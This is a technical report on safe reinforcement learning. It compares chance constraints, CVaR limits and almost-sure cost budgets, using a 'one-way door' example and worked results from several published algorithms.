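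As with an expected-cost budget, an agent can meet a chance constraint by mixing a cautious plan with a risky one. If the risky plan earns more reward but fails in 20 percent of episodes, an agent with a 1 percent failure limit can follow it in 5 percent of episodes, as long as the cautious plan never fails.

Schmid and colleagues prove that the best policy under an entry limit needs to mix at most two deterministic plans. Each plan can be plotted as a point by its performance and safety. Choosing randomly between two plans can give any point on the line between them, depending on the odds, and such lines are enough to reach the best available performance at every level of safety. The proof assumes that performance is an average over episodes. State entropy isn't, so a coverage-seeking agent may gain from mixing more than two plans.

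Khonji notes that efficient algorithms exist for constrained problems when policies can randomize, but that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even when planning only two steps ahead. His algorithm gets as close to the best deterministic policy as the user likes in polynomial time, provided that only a few states at any time can lead to the same later states.

The lottery defeats much of the purpose of the limit for somebody who cares about a single run. In the example above, the chance of failure is 1 percent before the agent draws a plan, but if it draws the bold plan, the chance rises to 20 percent, which is 20 times the stated limit.

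Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, give an example with a single decision. One action is free but always fails. The other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the designer requires success in 25 percent of episodes, the only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin between the two actions. This lowers the average cost from 1 to 0.5, compared with always taking the second action, because the policy chooses certain failure in half of the episodes on average.

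The proposed remedy is to optimize only the cost of safe runs, since fuel savings don't matter if the airplane crashes. If the method ignored only unsafe runs, the agent would have an incentive to crash during a high-cost run to remove it from the average. The method therefore also ignores safe runs above a certain cost. This requires the state to include the cost so far and a record of any failure.

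They tested the remedy on a simulated robot that had to reach a target among obstacles in at least 60 percent of runs, with 1,000 runs in each of four environments. Under the standard method, failed runs used little effort, between 0.68 and 0.96 on average, because the robot mostly stayed near the start. Under the new method they used between 4.10 and 6.85, because the robot failed while attempting risky shortcuts. Successful runs used less effort under the new method in all four environments, with reductions ranging from under 1 percent to 24 percent.

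The new method also has a safety guarantee for systems with continuous states. The computation divides the state space into a grid, and the guarantee limits how much this can reduce safety. The limit is proportional to episode length and, on a regular grid, to cell size. Shrinking the cells quickly increases the computation needed, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A version based on reinforcement learning avoids the grid, but its successful runs had higher costs in three of the four environments.

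This robot had a task. For a coverage-seeking agent, the corresponding change would be to count only the coverage achieved in safe episodes. The agent would then have no reason to go through the one-way door.

### The one-way door under a 1 percent limit

We now replace the budget of 25 with a chance constraint. We assume the agent can spread its time evenly within each area, so more time on the far side raises state entropy until that side's share of the time equals its share of the states. If the far side holds more than a few percent of the states, the agent maximizes entropy by spending as much time there as the constraint allows.

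With a 1 percent limit on going through, the agent should enter at the first step in one episode out of 100 and stay on the near side in the other 99. Entering later would use the same allowance but give it less time on the far side. The mean cost is 10, well within the old budget, but each episode in which the agent enters has a cost of 1,000, the highest possible.

The agent behaves very differently if its cost may exceed 25 in at most 1 percent of episodes. Entering with 25 steps left gives a cost of exactly 25, which is within the limit. The agent can therefore do this in 99 episodes out of 100 and enter at the first step in the remaining one, for a cost of 1,000. Its mean cost is 0.99 × 25 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 34.75.

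| Constraint | Episodes that end on the far side | Time on the far side | Mean cost | Highest cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean cost of at most 25 | 2.5% to 100% | 2.5% | 25 | 25 to 1,000 |
| At most 1% of episodes go through | 1% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| At most 1% of episodes cost more than 25 | 100% | 3.5% | 34.75 | 1,000 |

The cost-threshold limit thus allows a policy that breaks the expected-cost budget and ends every episode in an area with no way back. The threshold is wrong because it allows 25 steps beyond the door, even though the first is already irreversible. If each step beyond the door cost 26 instead of 1, any passage would exceed the threshold, and the two chance constraints would be identical.

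The entry limit is the better choice here because it applies to the passage itself, but it doesn't limit what happens afterwards. If one part of the far side were much worse than the rest, the agent could go there in all of its bad episodes.

### Random paths under a specification

*Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) combines a chance constraint with an entropy objective. The agent must have a probability of at least β of satisfying a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "never enter a red state, and eventually reach the green state and stay there".

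However, their objective is the entropy of paths, not of state occupancy. It measures how hard it is to predict the agent's whole sequence of states. An agent that follows one fixed tour through every state has the highest possible state entropy but zero path entropy. An agent that waits in one place and leaves at a random moment can have high path entropy while covering almost nothing.

The method works as follows:

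1. It translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that records progress toward satisfying the formula. The failure flag is a very simple automaton of this kind.
2. It adds the automaton's state to the agent's state. Satisfying the formula now means reaching certain regions of the enlarged state space and staying there.
3. It solves an optimization problem whose variables are the expected numbers of times that the agent takes each action in each state.

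The variables determine n(s), the expected number of visits to state s, and n(s,t), the expected number of moves from s to t. The program maximizes

−Σ n(s,t) × log(n(s,t)/n(s)), summed over all pairs of states,

subject to the condition that flows into and out of each state balance, and that the probability of reaching the accepted regions is at least β. The objective is concave and the conditions are linear, so the problem is convex and a standard solver can find the global optimum.

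An optimum may not exist, because these agents run without a time limit. The maximum entropy is infinite if the agent can stay in some region forever and keep making random moves there. It is unbounded if no such region exists but the agent can stay somewhere arbitrarily long before leaving. In all other cases it is finite. An agent that leaves a single state with probability q at each step is an example of the unbounded case. Its path entropy is 2 bits at q = 0.5, 4.7 bits at 0.1 and 8.1 bits at 0.01. The entropy grows without limit as q approaches zero, but at q = 0 the agent never leaves and the entropy is zero. Savas and colleagues handle unbounded cases by capping the expected time to completion. State entropy always has a finite maximum when the number of states is finite.

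One experiment varied β in an environment with 200 randomly connected states, including three unsafe states and one target, all absorbing. No policy could reach the target safely with probability above 0.75, so at least a quarter of runs failed even under the strictest feasible requirement. The maximum entropy was unbounded for every β above zero, so the researchers capped the expected time at 200 steps. As β fell, an observer needed more yes-or-no questions to predict the agent's path. A lower β rules out fewer policies, so some increase in entropy is expected, and the experiment confirms that the agent used the extra freedom to make its paths less predictable. The constraint limited only how often runs failed, and all three unsafe states counted equally.

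### Learning the limit from experience

These planning methods need to know the environment's transition probabilities. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, remove that requirement for limits on the probability that total discounted cost exceeds a threshold. Their algorithm samples every action in every state and works out which transition probabilities are consistent with the samples. For each candidate policy, it then computes the highest violation probability under any of them, tracking the remaining cost budget as part of the state. It returns the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that meet the limit even in this worst case.

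With high probability, the returned policy satisfies the original constraint. The number of samples required grows as

(states × actions) × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)],

where ε is the permitted loss of reward and ρ is a safety margin below the limit. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. For a 1 percent limit the margin can be at most 0.01, so 1/ρ² is at least 10,000. The result also applies only to deterministic policies, and it assumes that each action has few possible outcomes and that some solver can handle the planning problem.

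The algorithm was tested on a simulated power network with a battery, where the probability of excessive overload had to stay below 15 percent. With 5,000 samples per state and action, it found the best policy in all 60 trials. The comparison method, which used the shortcut from Markov's inequality, returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. With perfect knowledge of the network, the shortcut reduced the reward by only about 0.2 percent, so its main disadvantage in this case was the amount of data it needed.

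A second algorithm by Lu and Yi allows randomized policies and doesn't estimate transition probabilities. It tests its final candidate on fresh episodes and returns "unresolved" if the candidate doesn't pass, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. For a 1 percent limit, a margin of one percentage point and 95 percent confidence, their formula requires about 74,000 test episodes. The candidate passes if at most 0.5 percent of them fail.

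Mestres and colleagues address safety during training. Each update follows the direction that improves the objective, adjusted as little as possible to keep an estimate of the failure probability within the limit. If the initial policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy's failure probability exceeds the limit by at most the bias of the estimates plus an error that shrinks with more episodes. The bound is loose when the limit is small. The formula requires about 226,000 episodes per update to reduce the basic sampling error to one percentage point over 1,000 updates with 95 percent confidence.

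The researchers trained policies in simulation and ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. The drone flew between waypoints without collisions. These flights are evidence for the method, but not for the bound, because the practical version of the algorithm didn't meet all the assumptions of the theory.

Neither proof applies directly to a coverage-seeking agent, because state entropy can't be calculated by scoring each episode separately and averaging the scores. The penalty method of Wolf and colleagues does handle state entropy. If it assigned a cost only when the agent first entered an unsafe state, its budget would limit the probability of entry, although later entries would count for less because of discounting.

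## CVaR constraints: limiting the average of the worst episodes

A designer who cares about both how often bad episodes occur and how bad they are can limit the average cost of the worst episodes. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), or expected shortfall.

CVaR builds on the value at risk (VaR), which at level α is the smallest cost that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed. Requiring a VaR of at most 25 at the 1 percent level therefore means that at most 1 percent of episodes may cost more than 25. CVaR at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. It equals the mean cost at α = 100 percent and approaches the highest possible cost as α shrinks toward zero.

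Some papers instead define α as the share of episodes outside the tail. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) does this, so its CVaR at 0.9 is what this report calls CVaR at 10 percent.

CVaR at 10 percent distinguishes the steady policy from the mixed one in the three-room example only if it is applied to the total cost of each episode. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies CVaR to the cost of a single step drawn from long-run operation. This CVaR depends only on how often each state and action occurs. Both policies spend 2 percent of their steps in room C, so the worst 10 percent of steps have an average cost of 0.2 under either policy.

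### A formula for the tail average

Suppose that out of 100 equally likely episodes, 90 have a cost of 0, eight have a cost of 50 and two have a cost of 200. The mean cost is 8. At α = 5 percent, the worst five episodes are the two with a cost of 200 and three of those with a cost of 50, so the CVaR is (400 + 150)/5 = 110. The VaR is 50.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, developed a way to calculate VaR and optimize CVaR at the same time, for use on financial portfolios. It rests on the formula

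CVaR = min over t of { t + E[(C − t)+]/α },

where (C − t)+ is the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. In the example, t = 0 gives 160, t = 50 gives 110, t = 100 gives 140 and t = 200 gives 200. The minimum is at the VaR.

Papers on learning agents often describe CVaR as the average cost of all episodes that cost at least the VaR, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* treats the two definitions as equal. They are equal when costs vary continuously, but often many episodes cost exactly zero. If an agent goes through the one-way door at the first step in one episode out of 40, its VaR at the 10 percent level is zero. Every episode costs at least zero, so the second definition gives the overall mean of 25, while the true CVaR is 250.

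### What the limit guarantees

The worst episodes cost at least as much on average as all episodes together, so CVaR is never below the mean. Setting t = 0 in the formula gives an upper bound. For nonnegative costs,

E[C] ≤ CVaR ≤ E[C]/α.

A limit d on CVaR also bounds the probability of any cost k above d. If a fraction α or more of episodes cost at least k, the worst fraction α would have an average cost of at least k, which breaks the limit. So fewer do, and all of them are in the tail, where they contribute at least k × Pr(C ≥ k)/α to the average. Therefore

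Pr(C ≥ k) ≤ αd/k for every k above d.

This bound is Markov's inequality made stricter by a factor of α. The CVaR limit also implies a chance constraint, because fewer than a fraction α of episodes can exceed d. Unlike a chance constraint, it takes severity into account, so if a disaster's cost doubles, the agent may cause it only half as often.

A CVaR limit can still be looser than a budget on the mean if it is set higher. Any policy with a mean cost of at most 25 has a CVaR of at most 250 at the 10 percent level. A CVaR limit of 250 therefore allows every policy that the budget allows, as well as a policy that costs 250 in every episode. With a CVaR limit of 100, neither constraint implies the other. A policy that always costs 100 breaks only the budget, while the policy with a disaster in one episode out of 40 breaks only the CVaR limit. A CVaR limit of 25 or below is at least as strict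 as the budget.

### The one-way door under a CVaR limit

The agent can reach the new bound exactly by choosing when to enter the one-way door. The next table compares a mean budget of 25 with a limit of 25 on CVaR at 10 percent.

| Steps left at entry | Highest share of episodes, mean budget | Highest share of episodes, CVaR limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 500 | 5% | 0.5% |
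| 100 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 26 | 96% | 9.6% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

The CVaR limit allows entry at the first step in one episode out of 400, compared with one in 40 under the mean budget. Both allow entry with 25 steps left in every episode. An agent maximizing its time on the far side should enter at that point every time, because the mean can't exceed the CVaR and the two are equal only when every episode has the same cost.

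As with the mean, the remedy is to charge a cost of 1 at entry and nothing afterwards. Shapiro and Li (2026) show in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that the CVaR of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, divided by α and capped at 1. A CVaR constraint on this cost is therefore equivalent to a chance constraint on entry. For example, limiting CVaR to 0.1 at the 10 percent level (α = 0.1) means limiting entry to 1 percent of episodes.

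### Why the allowed policies are hard to search

Under an expected-cost budget, an agent can choose at random between two allowed policies and stay within the budget. A CVaR limit doesn't always permit this. Suppose that under one policy the agent goes through the door with 25 steps left in every episode, and under another it goes through at the first step in one episode out of 400. Both policies have a CVaR of 25. If the agent tosses a fair coin between them, 0.125 percent of episodes cost 1,000, 50 percent cost 25 and the rest cost nothing. The worst 10 percent then cost 37.2 on average, which breaks the limit.

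The formula shows why. For a fixed t, the expression inside the braces is an average over episodes, so mixing two policies averages its values. The minimum is at t = 25 for the first policy and t = 0 for the second, but the mixture must use one t for both. Its CVaR is therefore at least the average of the two policies' CVaRs. This means CVaR is concave in the distribution of costs, so the region allowed by a CVaR limit may not be convex. An algorithm that increases entropy step by step inside such a region may stop at a local maximum.

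Fixing t makes the problem convex again. The constraint becomes

E[(C − t)+] ≤ α(d − t),

which is an ordinary expected-cost budget in which the first t units of each episode's cost are free. The state must include the running total, so that the planner knows when the free allowance has run out. A policy meets the CVaR limit if it meets this budget for at least one t. With α = 10 percent and d = 25, the two extremes are familiar constraints. At t = 0 the mean cost must be at most 2.5, and at t = 25 no episode may cost more than 25. In between, at t = 10, the average cost beyond the first 10 units must be at most 1.5.

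If each step costs 0 or 1, only whole values of t matter. A planner can solve 26 convex problems, for t from 0 to 25, and keep the best solution. The largest problem needs 26 copies of every state, which is manageable in a small environment. In *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) also extend the state space when they apply a risk measure to an accumulated total. If costs can take any value, the running total is continuous, and many researchers have considered this approach too slow.

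### Step-by-step planning with a risk level

Those researchers instead tracked the current risk level, which lies between 0 and 1. The worst 10 percent of all episodes may include most of those that pass through a dangerous state and few of those that pass through a safe one, so the risk level can differ from state to state. The method starts by writing the CVaR at the start as a weighted average of the CVaRs from the possible next states, each at its own level. The tail is divided among those states in the way that makes the average worst. This gives the right value for a fixed policy.

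Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can fail when a planner uses it to choose the policy. In their example, α is 50 percent and the agent maximizes reward, so the worst episodes are those with the lowest reward. An episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, the agent can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that loses 50 with probability 40 percent and gains 100 otherwise. In the second, it always receives 10.

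If the agent takes the certain 0, the average reward in the worst half of episodes is 0. If it gambles, the average is −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the step-by-step method gives 4 because it lets the agent choose whichever action suits the way the tail has been divided. A real agent has to commit to one policy before that division. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help. The result refuted optimality claims for several published algorithms, but methods that track the running total are unaffected, and a similar decomposition works for VaR.

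Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that the computed value is never worse than the policy's true CVaR and can be better. An error in this direction is dangerous for a safety limit because the planner can accept a policy whose true CVaR is over the limit. They also found an environment in which the best policies for α = 25, 50 and 75 percent reach the same state with the same tracked level, but each must take a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each target level.

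CVaR can rank the same plans differently at the start of an episode and later on. Suppose that 90 percent of episodes cost nothing and the other 10 percent reach a difficult state, where a cautious plan always costs 50 and a risky one costs 200 with probability 20 percent and nothing otherwise. At the start, the worst 10 percent of episodes are those that reach this state, so the CVaR is 50 for the cautious plan and 40 for the risky one. Once the agent is there, the CVaR of the remaining cost, again over the worst 10 percent of outcomes, is still 50 for the cautious plan but 200 for the risky one. A limit of 45 would therefore allow only the risky plan at the start, even though that plan far exceeds the limit once the agent reaches the difficult state.

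Researchers call this time inconsistency. Applying CVaR again at every step and combining the results avoids it, but this calculates a different quantity. In the example, the risky plan would have a value of 200 from the start. Shapiro and Li note that, in the broad class of risk measures that includes CVaR, only the mean and the maximum can be built up from step-by-step versions in this way.

### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic and the bell curve

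Most learning algorithms skip exact planning and train a neural network, called a critic, to predict the costs that will follow each action. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (*WCSAC*; Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) uses one network to predict the mean of the future cost and another to predict its variance. The algorithm then assumes that the cost follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, for which CVaR has a simple formula. At α = 10 percent, CVaR is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations.

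Episode costs with rare disasters look nothing like a bell curve. Applying the formula to whole-episode costs shows that the error can go either way:

| Episodes with a cost | Cost of each | Level α | True CVaR | Bell-curve estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100 | 10% | 100 | 63 |
| 2.5% | 1,000 | 10% | 250 | 299 |
| 2.5% | 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 441 |
| 0.25% | 1,000 | 10% | 25 | 90 |

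In these cases, the bell-curve estimate is too low when the bad episodes make up the whole tail and too high when they make up only a small part of it. An agent that enters the one-way door at the first step in 0.25 percent of episodes meets a CVaR limit of 25, but the estimate would permit this in only about 0.02 percent of episodes.

Yang and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal on a map with a hazard. Each step in the hazard cost 1, and the limit was 15. They trained each method three times and ran the resulting policies for 300 episodes in total:

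| Method | Mean cost | Average cost of worst 10% | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Limit on the mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| CVaR at 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| CVaR at 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| CVaR at 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

With a limit on the mean, about 99 percent of the total cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes. This is almost the worst tail that a mean of 14.3 allows and much worse than the unconstrained agent's, though a single bad training run out of the three could account for most of it. A limit on the mean doesn't always produce such a tail. CPO, which also limits the mean, had a mean cost of 16.3 but averaged only 58.3 in its worst tenth of episodes. The CVaR constraint at 10 percent cut the tail average by about 90 percent, though the robot's return fell below zero.

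The algorithm adjusts its safety weight using the average of the critic's CVaR estimates over many stored steps. Low estimates in safe places can therefore offset high ones near a hazard, even though the stated constraint applies at every step. If the critic underestimates the tail, the penalty is too small.

### Quantile critics

A more flexible critic makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Given a fraction such as 0.9, it predicts the value that the cost will stay below with that probability. Training at 0.9 penalizes an underestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large overestimate, which pushes the prediction up to that value. Averaging the predictions for fractions between 0.9 and 1 gives the CVaR at 10 percent.

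*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* combines a quantile critic with a safety weight that depends on observed costs. It keeps a list of recent episode costs, calculates their CVaR and raises the weight if the CVaR is above the limit. The paper also proves that the error in the critic's CVaR is at most δ/√α, where δ is the root-mean-square error over all the predicted quantiles. This bound is about 3.2δ at α = 10 percent and 10δ at α = 1 percent.

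The researchers compared their method with five others on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. Their method had the lowest mean cost on seven tasks, including one tie, and stayed below the limit on all ten. In a driving simulator with a limit of 0.1, none of the methods met the limit, though theirs settled at the lowest cost. Because the Safety-Gymnasium results are mean costs, they show that a CVaR-based penalty makes an agent more careful on average, but not how large the remaining tail of high-cost episodes is.

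Extra caution can also keep an agent from finding a safe solution. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 if there is a hidden guard. The long route always costs 4. With a guard in 15 percent of episodes, the short route has a mean cost of 4.7, which is within the limit of 5, but its CVaR at 5 percent is 20. An agent that limited mean cost took the short route in all ten training runs. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, which limits CVaR, should have learned the long route, but it did so in only 60 percent of runs, and in 30 percent when the guard appeared in 10 percent of episodes. In the other runs, it took neither route.

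Their own algorithm, ORAC, trains several critics and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. While exploring, it favors actions with high reward and low tail cost under the more optimistic estimates. It learned the long route in 100 and 80 percent of runs.

McCarthy and colleagues also measured the tails of the trained policies in two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a limit of 10 and 100 episodes for each of ten training runs:

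| Task and level α | Limit on the mean | Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic | ORAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1, 50% | 25.4 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, 25% | 31.0 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, 50% | 29.4 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, 25% | 36.1 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

Both CVaR methods had far smaller tails than the agent with a limit on the mean, whose mean costs of 15.5 and 19.7 were over the limit. The CVaR methods still exceeded their own limit in several cases, and CVaR at a level of 25 or 50 percent gives little information about rare disasters. The researchers also tested a level of 5 percent in a simulation of a building with occasional power cuts. With a limit of 720, the tail averages were 861 for the agent with a limit on the mean, 700 for Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic and 703 for ORAC.

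ORAC is designed to produce a safe final policy, but it doesn't guarantee safety during training. Its optimism about untested actions could be especially harmful at a one-way door, because the agent may have to go through before its critics can correct that optimism.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to teams of agents. The agents update their policies one after another, each accounting for the others' latest changes, and a shared quantile critic estimates the tail of their joint cost. The theory assumes that what is riskiest for the team is the combination of what is riskiest for each agent separately.

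In six simulated locomotion tasks with speed limits, the method stayed within the limits and had a lower average cost in most tasks than a version that constrains the mean. In three tasks, its average cost was slightly higher than that of an existing method with a limit on the mean. Liu and colleagues attribute this to their method encouraging exploration. They report average costs rather than the tails of the cost distribution.

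### Randomness of actions is not coverage

All four of these algorithms build on soft actor-critic, a method that rewards an agent for acting unpredictably. It uses the action entropy

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over all actions,

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. This differs from state entropy, which depends on where the agent spends its time. In a long corridor, an agent that steps left or right at random has the highest possible action entropy, but after 1,000 steps it is typically only about 30 cells from where it started. An agent that walks straight ahead visits 1,000 new cells with an action entropy of zero.

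The two objectives also create different risks. Random actions can carry an agent into a hazard by accident. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a random policy had a mean cost of 49.1 and a tail average of 431.6 at the 10 percent level. They suggest requiring little or no action entropy where safety is critical. A coverage-seeking agent may still enter the hazard on purpose, even if its actions aren't random, because the reward −log p(s) is highest in states it has rarely visited.

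These experiments therefore don't show how a CVaR limit works on an agent that is rewarded directly for entering unfamiliar, dangerous states. In principle, a designer could give the same algorithms −log p(s) as their reward and update it as the occupancy changes.

### Rare disasters and small samples

The most serious practical objection to CVaR is that it depends on episodes that are rarely sampled. In a batch of 20 episodes, the worst 10 percent is two episodes. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives that the variance of a sampled CVaR constraint, relative to the signal, contains a term that scales as 1/(αN), where α is the tail fraction and N is the number of episodes. For tails of similar shape, lowering α from 10 to 1 percent therefore requires about ten times as many episodes for the same precision.

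In the one-way door example, an agent that goes through the door at the first step in one episode out of 400 has a true CVaR of 25 at the 10 percent level. About 95 percent of 20-episode batches contain no such episode, so their estimated CVaR is zero. Nearly all the others contain exactly one, which gives an estimate of 500. It takes about 1,200 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one entry.

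When a disaster occurs, CVaR is a much stronger warning than the mean. In the batch with one entry, the mean cost is 25 over the limit at 50, while the CVaR is 475 over. This sensitivity also makes CVaR hard to estimate. Shapiro and Li prove that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can change it by any amount if the added outcome is bad enough. An outcome much rarer than α barely changes VaR. This makes VaR easier to estimate, but only because it doesn't measure how bad the worst episodes are, which is what a safety constraint is supposed to limit. If episodes have a fixed length and each step has a maximum cost, CVaR's sensitivity is bounded. At the one-way door, an extra disaster in one episode out of a million can raise the CVaR at 10 percent by no more than 0.01.

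Learned critics can make better use of the few disasters that occur. Soft actor-critic methods store past experience and train on it repeatedly, so one bad episode can inform many updates and affect predictions for similar states. But if a kind of disaster has never happened in training, the critic has no data on it, and a quantile network can only extrapolate the disaster's cost.

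## Almost-sure budgets for a whole episode

CVaR limits an average over the worst episodes, so a single episode can still far exceed the limit if it is rare enough. An almost-sure budget rules out such episodes altogether. The condition is

P(C ≤ d) = 1.

"Almost surely" means "with probability one". The "almost" matters for infinite sequences. A fair coin tossed forever could in principle land heads every time, but the probability of this is zero. An episode with a fixed number of steps, each with finitely many possible outcomes, has no such exceptions, so the budget holds in every run that could occur, however unlikely.

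Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the example of landing an airplane, where success with probability 0.99 may not be enough.

If an agent picks one of two plans at random at the start of each episode, both plans have to stay within the budget, even if one is rarely picked. Conversely, any random choice between allowed plans is itself allowed. The achievable occupancies under an almost-sure budget therefore form a convex set, which a CVaR limit doesn't guarantee.

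### Tracking the remaining budget

To follow such a rule step by step, the agent has to know how much it has already spent. The standard construction adds this information to the state:

1. At the start of the episode, the remaining budget z equals d.
2. After each step, the algorithm subtracts that step's cost from z.
3. The policy chooses its next action from the ordinary state and z together.
4. The algorithm forbids actions that could take z below zero, or penalizes the agent when z falls below zero.

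Costs are never negative, so once z falls below zero, it stays below zero. It is therefore nonnegative at the end if and only if it has been nonnegative throughout. Wachi and colleagues use this to prove that an almost-sure budget is equivalent to limiting the cost of each step to whatever remains of the budget.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, show why the policy needs this record. Their robot can take either of two safe paths through a hazard, but the paths cross, and switching from one to the other at the crossing can break the budget. Suppose the first path costs 20 before the crossing and 3 after it, while the second costs 3 before and 20 after. Each costs 23 in total, which is within a budget of 25, but switching from the first to the second costs 40. The robot's position at the crossing is the same on both paths,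 so the policy needs z to determine which continuation is safe.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, give an even simpler example. An agent can go left, which earns a reward of 1 and causes one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. With an almost-sure limit of 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. A policy without memory must always go right, because any fixed nonzero chance of going left could produce six lefts in a row.

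If the limit of 5 applies only to expected damage, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It also earns 5 on average, but about a third of its episodes have more than 5 units of damage, and 2.6 percent have at least 20.

Tracking z also keeps the planning problem convex for a coverage-seeking agent. The planner removes actions that could lead to overspending and maximizes state entropy using the remaining actions.

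### The one-way door under an almost-sure budget

With a budget of 25, the agent can go through the door in every episode once 25 steps are left.

An algorithm that looks only one step ahead would get this wrong. Going through at the start of an episode has an immediate cost of 1, well within the budget. But 25 steps later the budget is gone and every available action adds further cost, so the planner has to reject the first step to avoid being forced over budget later.

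If the agent enters the far side with exactly 25 steps left in every episode, it can still spend as much time there as the expected-cost budget allows. The almost-sure budget rules out episodes with very high costs, but every episode may still end in an area from which the agent cannot return.

However, an almost-sure budget can reduce coverage. If the far side is a corridor 100 cells long and the agent moves one cell per step, it can never get beyond the 25th cell. Under the expected-cost budget, it could enter at the first step in one episode out of 40 and walk to the end, though those episodes would have a very high cost.

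Charging 26 for going through, more than the whole budget, would forbid the far side outright.

### Forbidding an overspend or penalizing it

Castellano and colleagues forbid every action that might break the budget. For each state and action, they calculate the minimal budget that is enough to continue safely:

k(s,a) = max over possible next states s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k(s′,a′)].

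Damage on each transition counts as 1 if it is possible and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the worst possible outcome of the current action (the maximum) and the best choice afterwards (the minimum). Starting from zero everywhere, the algorithm applies this formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. A policy that depends on the state and the remaining budget is safe exactly when it never takes an action whose minimal budget exceeds what remains. If every action in a state needs more than the whole budget, the agent must never enter that state, so the planner can drop it from the problem.

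The formula uses only which transitions are possible, not how probable they are. An algorithm that learns from samples therefore has to see each possible transition just once. If the rarest one has probability μ, the number of samples needed for each state and action is

(1/μ) × log(2 × states² × actions / δ),

where δ is the permitted chance of missing something. With 100 states, four actions and δ at 5 percent, this comes to about 1,430 samples if μ is 1 percent, and about 14 million if μ is one in a million. If the algorithm misses a rare transition, it treats it as impossible and may approve an action that can break the budget. The method also assumes that the algorithm can sample any action in any state on demand, including the dangerous ones. That is reasonable in a simulator but hardly on a physical robot.

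Sauté RL instead penalizes exceeding the budget. Each step has its ordinary task cost while z is nonnegative and an infinite cost once z falls below zero. Any policy with a finite expected cost must then stay within the budget with probability one, so the best such policy also solves the original problem. This changes only the environment, so any standard learning algorithm can train on it.

Training can't use infinite penalties, so in practice a finite number n replaces infinity. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal value approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. Any finite n, however, only discourages breaking the budget and doesn't rule it out. Suppose n is 200, charged at every step after the budget is broken, and an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking it with 100 steps left. The expected penalty is about 0.2, so the agent should take the risk if doing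 so improves its task performance by more than that.

The penalty is also the same whether the agent exceeds the budget by a little or a lot. Once z is negative, the agent receives the penalty n at every remaining step whatever it does, so it has no reason to limit further damage. When n is finite, the method resembles a chance constraint with a fixed penalty for failure.

A finite penalty, like a finite multiplier, can't keep an agent that maximizes state entropy away from a state altogether. But if the agent can divide its time freely, a penalty of n per step reduces a state's occupancy to about e^(−n) times that of an unpenalized state. That is 0.7 percent at n = 5 and two in a billion at n = 20. The ideal agent would therefore be almost perfectly safe at moderate penalties. A trained agent may not find this optimum, and the convergence proof doesn't cover entropy-maximizing agents, because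 it assumes a fixed, bounded task cost.

Sootla and colleagues tested several values of the penalty n on a double pendulum with a budget of 40. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs. Raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased the number again, which they attribute to numerical problems, since ordinary task costs in this environment lie between 0 and 1. So in practice, a designer can't approach the guarantee simply by choosing an enormous penalty.

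They also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the penalty, the agent behaved like an unconstrained one. Without z in its state, the agent left much of its budget unused and did considerably worse at its task. It apparently acted cautiously because it couldn't tell how much of the budget it had used.

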